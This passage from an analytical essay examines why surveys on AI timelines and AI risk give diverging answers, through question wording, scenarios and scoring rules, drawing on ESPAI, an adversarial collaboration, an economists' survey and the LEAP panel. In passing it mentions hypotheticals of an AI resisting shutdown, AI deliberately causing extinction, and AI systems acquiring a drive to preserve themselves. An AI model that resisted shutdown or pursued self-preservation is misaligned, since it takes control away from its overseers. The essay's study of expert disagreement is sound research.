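Both groups thought machines would be able to do every task decades before they could do the job of an AI researcher. Respondents who had studied in Asia even gave this one job a slightly later date than all jobs together, so for them it accounts for the whole gap. The gap therefore can't come only from the difference between automating one hard job and automating all jobs.

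The 2023 survey had a similar pattern. One of its tasks was to take a research question in machine learning, carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without human help. Respondents put this 19 years away, HLMI 24 years away, and the job of AI researcher later than both. They may well think that research involves much more than producing papers, because they know the job first-hand and its less obvious parts come easily to mind.

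However, the word "occupation" doesn't add decades to every forecast. In 2016, regional estimates ranged from 10 to 13 years for truck drivers and from 10 to 20 years for retail salespeople. Any difference in meaning must matter mainly for jobs that respondents consider hard to automate.

These results fit a difference in meaning but don't prove one, because answer instability would produce the same numbers. A respondent might agree, if asked, that a job is nothing more than its tasks, and still give a later date for the job because "AI researcher" brings to mind particular difficulties that "every task" doesn't.

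### The assumption of undisrupted science

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People forecasting FAOL could allow for events that might stop research, such as a world war or an economic collapse, so their probabilities should be lower even if they regarded the two milestones as the same event.

The raw answers show how much disruption they would have had to expect. If HLMI implies FAOL, then

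P(FAOL by a date) ≥ P(HLMI by that date, if science is undisrupted) × P(science is undisrupted)

For 20 years ahead, the mean answers were 12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.35, so the chance of undisrupted science could be at most about 35%. Respondents would have had to expect, on average, at least a 65% chance of a major disruption within 20 years. This calculation treats group averages as one person's views, but 65% is so high that a more careful calculation would probably lead to the same conclusion.

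The pattern over time also counts against this explanation. If disruption explained the gap, FAOL's probability should become a smaller fraction of HLMI's over time, because the chance that science has escaped disruption can only fall. The fraction was 33% at 10 years (6.0% against 18.3%) and 35% at 20 years. To fit these figures, disruption would have to be very likely in the first decade and then very unlikely in the second. The missing assumption may account for some of the gap, but it is very unlikely to account for most of it.

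### The questions that came first

Before forecasting FAOL, respondents estimated when machines would be able to do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They also named an existing job they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Respondents forecasting HLMI did not answer similar questions first.

This exercise could easily lead to later dates. Suppose someone gives each of ten hard jobs a 90% chance of being automatable by 2070 and treats them as independent. The chance that all ten are automatable by then is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The same arithmetic applies to ten hard tasks, but a person who reads "every task" without preparation may never think of the hardest ones. Support theory also predicts later dates, because naming jobs that might not be automatable makes full automation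 seem less likely.

People forecasting HLMI may not have searched for the hardest task. Respondents to the 2023 survey predicted that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. That is three years later than their forecast for HLMI, which supposedly includes every task that human workers do. This is only a hint, because the difference is small and such problems are arguably beyond nearly all human workers.

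Forecasts for FAOL, by contrast, seem to follow forecasts for the last job. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who named years, leaving out the most extreme answers. The date moved about 38 years closer for FAOL and about 32 for the last job, but only 12 for HLMI. These figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for FAOL runs from 13 to 62 years), but they suggest that respondents used their answer about the last job to date FAOL, which is sensible because all jobs are automatable only when the last one is.

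The survey can't show how much difference the earlier questions made, because everyone who forecast FAOL had answered them. The questions might have had little effect, if respondents would have thought of hard jobs anyway. Or they might account for most of the gap, in which case a similar list of tasks should produce much later dates for HLMI.

### Adoption and physical work

In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues mention two other possible misreadings, based on testing the questions. (AI Impacts had test respondents talk aloud as they took the survey.) People might include physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks, or they might forecast when employers will replace workers rather than when machines will be able to do the work. The later journal article leaves out both suggestions.

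Respondents' written answers about which occupations machines would match last cast doubt on the idea that physical work is the main obstacle. If it were, respondents should have named builders, plumbers or nurses. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard groups of occupations. The largest group was computing and mathematics with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. Healthcare includes a lot of physical work, but the two largest groups include little. The late date for AI researchers is another reason to doubt that physical work is the main obstacle.

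Adoption is harder to rule out as an explanation. Both questions ask respondents to think about feasibility, but a phrase like "full automation of labor" may still make them imagine a society in which nobody works. If they were adding time for adoption, though, they should have added it to truck driving and retail as well. In 2016 they expected machines to be capable of truck driving within 10 to 13 years, so they can't have allowed more than that for adoption, and probably allowed much less. Adoption could explain a gap of fifty years only if respondents considered it mainly for the hardest jobs, or only when they reached the final question about all labor.

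### Other definitions in earlier surveys

Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts in 2012 and 2013 defined HLMI as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. These dates are much closer to ESPAI's dates for tasks than to its dates for occupations, even though the definition refers to professions. The definition is much easier to satisfy than ESPAI's, because the machine only has to match a typical human in most professions, and there is no limit on cost. Grace and colleagues based their own definition on it and deliberately made it more demanding.

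In *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020), Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks people are paid to do. The median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so going from 90% to 99% doubled the forecast time. If people read "every task" as "nearly every task" but take "every occupation" literally after naming the last job to be automated, a gap of several decades would not be surprising.

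*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey that set the threshold at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Respondents gave an even chance of reaching it by 2060, almost the same as ESPAI's dates for every task, 2061 and 2060. This fits the idea that many people ignore the word "every" and forecast a general notion of human-level AI. Alternatively, the 2019 sample may have been more cautious, in which case it would have given a later date if asked about every task.

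Toby Walsh's survey of AI and robotics experts offers the closest comparison, because its question was almost identical to the HLMI one. Grace and colleagues report medians of 2061 for Walsh's AI experts, 2065 for the roboticists and 2057 for their own respondents. These dates from different groups fall within eight years of each other, far less than the gap of about seventy years that appeared when people drawn at random from one group were asked different questions.

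These surveys differ in respondents, year and format as well as in definition, so none of them is a controlled test of wording. Differences in respondents, year or format could have hidden or exaggerated any effect of wording.

### An experiment to separate the causes

ESPAI randomly assigned respondents to forecast either HLMI or FAOL, so the gap can't reflect two populations of researchers with different beliefs about AI. Selective skipping is also unlikely to have produced the gap, since at least 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

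Respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the difference between the questions caused the gap. But the FAOL version changed the noun, the assumption and the earlier questions all at once, so we can't tell which change was responsible. The evidence mainly suggests that the gap comes from what respondents understand by an occupation and from the hard jobs they had just considered. The first would be question mismatch and the second answer instability, but the existing data can't separate them.

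A factorial experiment could. It would vary each feature independently and randomly give each respondent one combination.

| Feature | One version | Other version | What an effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | Every task | Every occupation | Mismatch or instability, depending on the follow-up |
| Assumption | Science continues undisrupted | No assumption | Mismatch, because the conditions differ |
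| Earlier questions | None | Four examples, then the hardest case | Instability, because the event is the same |
| Explanation of feasibility | The current instruction | The same, with an example of a job that machines can do but people still hold | Mismatch, because some people were forecasting adoption |

Four features with two versions each make 16 questionnaires. In the versions about tasks, the earlier questions would cover four particular tasks and the task likely to be automated last. Half of the respondents to each questionnaire should name years, and the other half should give probabilities for dates that are the same in every questionnaire, so that the effect of the answer format can be separated from the other effects.

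The samples needn't be larger than ESPAI's. In 2023 its two questions received 2,488 answers, or about 155 for each of the 16 questionnaires. To measure the effect of one feature, researchers would compare everyone who saw one version with everyone who saw the other, about 1,244 people on each side. If individual probabilities for 20 years ahead have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the margin of error is about 2.4 points. The gap between the mean answers in 2023 was 22 points, so the experiment could detect a feature responsible for a fifth of it. If half of the respondents named years instead of probabilities, the margin for the rest would be about 3.3 points, still small enough to detect such a feature. Combinations of features would be harder to measure. For example, the margin doubles when researchers test whether the earlier questions matter more for occupations than for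 tasks.

If the noun changed people's answers, the reason would still be unclear, so each respondent should then answer the question with the other noun too. The survey would ask whether machines could be able to do every task while some occupation remained beyond them, and let people revise both dates. Those who say yes, describe such an occupation and keep their dates apart have two events in mind. Those who say no and bring their dates together had one event in mind and dated it differently because of the wording. If most people moved their HLMI date later rather than their FAOL date earlier, the widely quoted HLMI date of 2047 would be the less stable of the two.

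## How the gap changes with the outcome, the deadline and the scenario

In ESPAI, similar researchers gave dates decades apart for two questions that sounded nearly alike. In the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, two groups disagreed widely about existential catastrophe by 2100 but nearly agreed when the question covered more kinds of harm and a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same participants several such questions. The table lists the median answers from the narrowest question to the widest.

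| What AI causes | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds | Log-odds gap (base ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 208 | 2.3 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 47 | 1.7 |
| Any of six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

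In natural logarithms the four gaps are 5.3, 3.8, 1.9 and 0.4, which fall in the same proportions.

Three of the six bad outcomes are routes to extinction: people use AI to bring it about, AI brings it about deliberately, or AI causes it by accident. The fourth is a fall in the human population to below half its 2023 level. In the last two, most people survive but live badly, either because some humans use AI to do great harm or because AI lowers well-being without anyone directing it to. Living badly means that the median country scores below 4 out of 10 on the life-evaluation scale of the World Happiness Report. (The median country for 2020 to 2022, Bolivia, scored 5.7.)

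### Why the scale changes the conclusion

In log-odds, the gap shrinks at every step. Widening the outcome while keeping the 2100 deadline removes about 65% of it, which suggests that the groups mainly disagree about how severe the harm will be. In percentage points, widening the outcome increases the gap from 20 points to 27, and only extending the deadline reduces it, which would suggest that the groups mainly disagree about timing.

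Part of the fall in the log-odds gap is mechanical. Suppose both groups agreed that some other disaster, unrelated to extinction, had a 5% chance of happening, and a new question covered either event. Adding five points to each forecast gives 25% and 5.12%. The gap is still 20 percentage points, but the log-odds gap has dropped from 2.3 to 0.8, the same as in the third row of the table. It drops because the shared five points make up most of the lower forecast, even though neither group has changed its mind about extinction or discovered a misunderstanding.

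Percentage points also have a weakness, since they understate how differently the groups see the narrowest question. Neither scale necessarily reflects what people would do about the risk. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. On that view, a gap of 24 points, or 1.5 in log-odds, should not change policy.

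### What the wider questions add

Most of the disagreement about existential catastrophe already appears in the answers about mass death. If we treat each group's medians as one person's views, the concerned group gives a disaster that kills over 60% of people about a 62% chance of being existential (20 / 32), and the skeptics give it 12% (0.12 / 1). These estimates differ by a factor of five, whereas the probabilities of mass death differ by a factor of 32. The calculation ignores existential catastrophes that take longer than five years, but it supports the researchers' view that the dispute is about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

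The groups' forecasts are closer when the six bad outcomes are combined, partly because the groups have different outcomes in mind. Participants also gave separate probabilities for each of the six outcomes and for several better futures.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by any of the three routes | 15.5% | About 0.05% |
| Population below half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
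| Well-being below 4 out of 10, by either route | 3% | 6.5% |
| Powerful AI in wide use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in wide use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but few people use it | 4% | 20.4% |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The figures for extinction and low well-being are approximate because they are sums of medians, but the two groups clearly differ. Extinction makes up about two thirds of the concerned group's total for the six bad outcomes and less than 1% of the skeptics'. Most of the skeptics' total is low well-being, which they consider more likely than the concerned group does. If a member of each group said that AI had a substantial chance of going badly, they would seem to agree while expecting quite different things, which Chalmers would recognise as verbal agreement.

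Another explanation, suggested by support theory, is that listing six bad outcomes raised the skeptics' total by making them think of dangers they had overlooked. This doesn't seem to have happened for extinction, since their probabilities for the three routes to it add up to less than the 0.12% they gave existential catastrophe, although that figure also includes a permanent collapse. No separate question allows the same check for low well-being.

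The near-agreement over a thousand years, in the last row of the first table, combines two large disagreements in opposite directions. The concerned group gave the bad outcomes a higher chance than the skeptics did before 2100, but a lower chance after it. For 2100 to 2200, the concerned group's figure was 3% and the skeptics' was 12%. For 2200 to 3023, the figures were 1% and 20%, which makes the skeptics' odds about 25 times the concerned group's.

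If humanity reached 2100 without any of these outcomes, the medians for each period imply that the concerned group would put the chance of one in the next nine centuries at about 6% (4 / 65), and the skeptics at about 35% (32 / 92.4). The concerned group seems to think powerful AI will determine fairly quickly whether things go well or badly, while the skeptics seem to expect the risk to last much longer. The skeptics' 35% is rough, because their medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, while the 30% in the table comes from their median of 70% for avoiding all six outcomes. Both totals are close to the concerned group's 40%.

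### Different questions, or a dispute about speed and severity

These results fit the view that people who talk about "AI risk" are often answering different questions. *P(doom)*, the usual shorthand for someone's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, has no fixed outcome or date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard way to calculate the probability.

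The skeptics' answers rose from 0.12% for the narrowest question to 30% for the widest. That is a log-odds difference of 2.6, larger than the gap between the two groups on any single question. The concerned group's answers changed by only 0.4. If a skeptic answered the widest question and a concerned participant the narrowest, the skeptic would give the higher number, 30% against 20%.

Several skeptics were aware that their forecasts depended on the outcome and deadline they were given. James said that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Blake put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because Blake was also concerned about the risk, and was among the skeptics only for giving extinction by 2100 a low probability. Blake gave mass death a 1.5% chance, compared with 0.2% for existential catastrophe, and thought it important that any disaster counted if it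 depended on advances in AI after 2022. Blake expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that almost any disaster other than an asteroid strike would probably involve it, including a nuclear war that followed a shift in the balance of power. Someone who pictured only an AI attacking humanity would be forecasting a much narrower event.

On the other reading, the disagreement persists on the wider questions, which show where it lies. All participants answered the same written questions, and the two groups gave nearly the same probability of powerful AI by 2100 (88% and 90%), yet their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force were 2045 and 2450. The skeptics explained their later date by suggesting that AI might run short of useful training data, remain a tool like the internet, or cost too much for wide use. Humans and AI might also merge so gradually that the change would fit none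 of the survey's outcomes.

The concerned group also gave a 38% chance to one of the survey's better futures, a world with well-being above 8. That is almost three times the skeptics' figure, so the concerned group is not uniformly pessimistic. The two groups differ in their beliefs about the speed and severity of change. The concerned group expects AI to change the world enormously, while the skeptics put more weight on futures that resemble the present.

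The second reading is more convincing for the 22 participants, who had precise questions and two months to think about them. The first is more useful for understanding public arguments in which nobody states an outcome or a date. The ladder gives some idea of how large a mismatch could be in those arguments, but not of how often people have such different questions in mind.

Even the near-agreement on powerful AI may be less complete than it looks, because the term covers both a system that only just outperforms humans at thinking in nearly all fields and a vastly superhuman one. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the same problem with conditional forecasts. If forecasters are told to assume that an AI resists being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine it defying a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may imagine a trivial incident that only technically counts.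 They could give very different forecasts even if they would react identically to the same actual event. One remedy is to describe the assumed AI in more detail.

### Forecasts that fix the scenario

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for forecasts of the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the economists and AI experts they contacted completed it, so they weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited.

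Participants forecast the economy as they expected it to develop, and then again under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
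- In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, compresses years of research into months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios did not specify how widely businesses would adopt AI. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

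Economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts moved further apart when both groups were given the same AI scenario. This suggests that different expectations about AI were not the main reason they disagreed.

| Median forecast of annual growth in US GDP | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, no scenario | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
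| 2045–2049, no scenario | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

For the late 2040s, the gap between economists and AI experts was half a percentage point without a scenario and 1.8 points when both assumed rapid progress. Economists also disagreed more with one another under the rapid scenario. The middle half of their forecasts for 2025 to 2029 ran from 2.0% to 3.0% without a scenario and from 2.9% to 4.5% with the rapid one. Many of them doubted that AI would transform the economy quickly even if it had the abilities the scenario described. They cited the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

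### Splitting the disagreement

Karger and colleagues also calculated how much of the total spread came from each source. They began with a standard identity:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Here Y is an outcome such as growth, and S is the scenario. The first term is the average variance within a scenario, and the second is the variance between the scenarios' average outcomes. The researchers then split each term into the uncertainty individual forecasters expressed and the disagreement between them. The table shows the results for economists.

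| Share of total variance | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Individuals' uncertainty across scenarios | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement across scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

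Most of the spread is each economist's own uncertainty, not disagreement between economists. For growth in 2030, 98% of the disagreement (16.1 / 16.4) is about what would happen within a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI, and much less about how fast it will progress. They contrast this with Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

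The 98% figure is probably too high. The researchers had full distributions only for the rapid scenario and for the forecasts with no scenario, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one. But economists disagreed about how likely those two were, with the middle half giving the slow scenario anywhere from 17% to 60%. Any effect of that disagreement on growth forecasts was counted in the wrong row of the table. The effect should be modest, because economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. On a rough calculation, correcting for it would lower the 98% to about 85%, which would not change the main conclusion.

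A more important limitation is that these economists expected the scenario to make little difference to growth. If two of them both expected growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.3% otherwise, but gave the rapid scenario probabilities of 7% and 20%, their overall forecasts would be 2.37% and 2.50%. If they both expected rapid AI to bring growth of 30%, as some writers on explosive growth have suggested, the same probabilities would give forecasts of 4.2% and 7.8%. The share of disagreement that comes from different views about AI progress might therefore not be so small among people who expect AI to transform the economy.

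Some of the disagreement within a scenario may also be question mismatch. Each scenario combined mental and physical abilities, so two people who accepted the rapid scenario might have imagined different mixtures, or progress far beyond the description. Karger and colleagues think the effect was small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower in robotics. The researchers also suspect that participants stayed too close to the historical figures that the survey displayed prominently. That would be answer instability, and it may have made the groups look more alike than they are.

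A comparison with LEAP supports the main finding, because LEAP's panelists gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026 but forecast much the same economic outcomes.

### How much the scenario assumes

Another exchange seems to support Cunningham. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both appeared in April 2025 and describe very different futures. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy gradually. That November, both sides published a joint essay on what they agreed on (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*).

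In a joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor and three forecasters from *AI 2027* agree that AI will broadly remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. Strong AGI would learn, adapt to new situations, act independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, its effects will not be normal at all. Their dispute about AI's effects therefore largely disappears when they assume the same AI, but they still disagree about whether and when such AI will arrive. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

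The two results are compatible because "strong AGI" assumes much more than the economists' rapid scenario does. Strong AGI can switch to new tasks as old ones are automated, which removes a common reason to expect gradual change. The agreement also assumes that companies have already deployed the AI, whereas Karger and colleagues left deployment open, so their participants could still disagree about it.

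The same beliefs can produce either result. Two forecasters might each see a 50% chance that highly capable AI will exist by 2030, but disagree about whether businesses would then adopt it widely, with one giving this an 80% chance and the other 10%. Both think wide adoption would bring very fast growth. If they are asked to assume only that capable AI exists, they agree on how likely that assumption is but disagree about the effects. If they are asked to assume wide adoption as well, they agree about the effects, but one gives the combined assumption a 40% probability and the other 5%. Whether their dispute seems to be about AI or about economics can therefore depend on which events they are asked to assume.

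Narayanan and Kapoor draw that line in an unusual place, because they regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. They think that AI could become that capable only through long experience in the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. By their account, strong AGI within a decade would mean that their whole view had failed, so they concede less than it first appears by agreeing about what would follow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses why a "middle ground" between the two positions is hard to find.

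Questions about the near future didn't separate the two sides either. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, several of the essay's authors looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. All of them thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They disagreed about what that would mean, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider benchmark scores poor evidence that AI can do the corresponding jobs. The agreement about dates may not have lasted. In the essay, both sides said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side "only barely" thought so. A year later, the AI Futures Project thought that its similar milestone, TED-AI, could well arrive before 2028.

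### Tools, agents and unfamiliar arguments

People can imagine different kinds of advanced AI even when its level of ability is fixed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system could meet that definition whether it answers questions on request or pursues its own goals.

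The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw it as an agent that might resist control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters seem more likely to reflect different beliefs than different understandings of the questions, because the statement about goals explicitly referred to future AI, which makes it less likely that the first cluster had today's software in mind.

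The labels "worried" and "unworried" fit these respondents badly. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think a risk is exaggerated and still worth working on, but either answer alone would give a misleading picture of their views.

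Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about the main arguments for concern. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 33% said the same of the alignment problem. (In the abstract, Field writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) Field suggests that communication about AI safety should start with better explanations of these ideas.

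Familiarity with the subject may make people more concerned, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. The sample is also weak evidence about AI researchers in general. About 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them.

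The adversarial collaboration better tests whether people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments for concern. Its skeptics learned the main ones, including instrumental convergence, but their median forecast hardly moved. One skeptic raised their forecast after discussing instrumental convergence, but later lowered it because they expected regulation to restrict open-source work and AI progress to stagnate. They started at 3% and finished at 2%.

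## Whether forecasters answer the question as written

The skeptics and the concerned had two months to study their questions, while experts on the LEAP panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys. A precise question removes differences in understanding only if forecasters answer it as written, and in one well-documented case many of them probably didn't.

### The 23% chance of rapid progress

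*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. That scenario, in which AI can even write prize-winning novels, is much like the rapid one in the economists' survey. But the survey had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask which of three scenarios best matches progress so far.

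Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election model that predicts a candidate will win 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 70% or a 90% chance of winning. titotal then took up the argument and separated three questions that the survey's report had confused. The last column of the table gives the correct answers for someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't.

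| Question | Where it appeared | Correct answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | The report's main text | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | A footnote, as titotal reads it | 23% |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself | 36% or 20%, depending on the scoring |

In this example "rapid" gets the most votes only if progress really is rapid, so the first two answers are equal. They differ if the panel as a whole might reach the wrong verdict. titotal's version of the example uses 90% and 20% as the chances that the panel collectively picks "rapid", which makes the overall chance of that verdict 36%.

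The answer to the survey's question depends on how the institute scores it, because the true share will be either 90% or 20% and any single answer is a compromise. With squared-error scoring, the penalty is the square of the distance between the answer and the result, and the best answer is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36.1%

Under squared-error scoring, an answer of 36% has an expected penalty of about 868 squared percentage points, against 1,039 for a forecaster who enters their own 23% probability of rapid progress. Under absolute-error scoring, the penalty is the distance between the answer and the result, so the best answer is the median result. That is 20%, because the panel's share will be 20% in 77% of cases. The expected penalty is then 16 points, compared with about 25 for an answer of 36%.

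titotal reports that the institute uses squared error. The question told panelists only that an "intersubjective metric" would reward truthful answers, and referred them to a separate tab for details. It seems unlikely that many of them worked out the best answer during a long survey.

### What the published figure could mean

Under squared-error scoring, we can work backwards from a predicted share to a belief about AI. If p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share that would choose it if it didn't, then

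predicted share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

and so p = (predicted share − b) / (a − b). The table applies this to the published 23%, treating the experts' average as one person's answer.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it if it doesn't | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

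The same answer could therefore come from people whose odds on rapid progress differ by a factor of about eleven, a log-odds gap of 1.0. The share equals the probability only if the panel is unanimous and always right. Bouchard illustrated the problem by asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. Squared-error scoring works well here, because the best answer for someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely is 51%, even though the result will be close to 0% or 100%. AI progress is harder, since experts could watch the same events and still disagree about which scenario had come true.

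All of this assumes that panelists answered the printed question, and at least one did not. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, wrote under Bouchard's post that he had taken the question to be about the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. He called his own mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. The wording made such mistakes easy. Panelists first read a question about the panel's votes, but then read an instruction to select the scenario that "best represents your views". Three and a half pages followed, mostly describing the scenarios, without restating the question.

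Panelists also misread a question about students' use of AI. titotal notes that the institute left it out of its analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation". This suggests the institute looks for such problems, though it missed the earlier one in its report.

The public's answers also make more sense as predictions about a panel. Murphy and colleagues found that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of 68 comparisons, yet gave "rapid" a higher figure, 26% against 23%. People may have expected AI experts to be easily impressed by AI, which would raise their answers even if they didn't expect rapid progress themselves. When asked directly for the probability that AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium" by 2040, comparable to the Industrial Revolution, the public gave a lower average than the experts, 22% against 32%. This contrast is only suggestive, because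 that question covers a longer period and concerns AI's impact, not its abilities.

Misreading could account for much of the spread among the experts too. The middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 30%. In titotal's example, the same belief gives 20%, 23% or 36% depending on the question and the scoring, a range of 16 points. Nobody knows how many panelists read the question each way, so we can't subtract the effect of misreading from the observed spread.

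### The institute's defence

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. It now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the printed question accurately, but it can't fix the answers of people who had another question in mind.

Ezra Karger and Connacher Murphy, who discussed the criticism with titotal, defended asking about the panel's vote. The institute wants to learn which forecasters are accurate, but people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario has come true, and a vote gives the question an answer that everyone can check. titotal accepts this as a reason to include some questions of this kind, but would also have asked panelists for their own probability of rapid progress. LEAP already asks some questions it can't score. It says the one about a "technology of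 the millennium" will not resolve because it is inherently subjective, and it offers prizes for the best explanations instead.

Karger also argued that asking about other people can remove personal bias. Suppose a panelist, Bob, will call progress "rapid" whatever happens. His forecast of what his peers will say is still informative, and the institute can reward him for getting it right. titotal replied that readers can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel using one number. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that the panel picks "rapid" because they think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel completely, or because they think the panel will answer at random.

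Karger objected that the error had little effect on the report, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the error doesn't undermine the rest of the report, but added that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that people often quote single figures from long reports. Both points seem right. Mathers still thought the answers were suggestive, since people who expect almost a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" probably put the chance of very advanced AI above one in 100,000. That is a reasonable use of the 23%, but the figure can't be compared with someone else's 10% or 40% chance of rapid progress.

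### Whether the slow scenario was slow

Bouchard's original complaint was that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. As in the economists' slow scenario, AI does day-long software jobs and robots load dishwashers. But AI also resolves most customer complaints, makes songs as good as a major record label's, and plans and books a family holiday. Panelists had no slower scenario to choose. Bouchard considered the slow scenario AGI or nearly so, put its probability by 2030 well below 1 in 1,000, and worried about anchoring, in which a figure or description shown to people pulls their answers towards it. A panelist who sees this much progress labelled "slow" may conclude that normal progress must be greater.

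Murphy and colleagues had described the same scenario as a plateau at "close-to-current levels". In reply to Bouchard, Murphy said that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, also thought that most of the listed abilities were close to what AI could do in 2025. Some readers therefore understood the scenario as a standstill, while another reader understood it as almost AGI.

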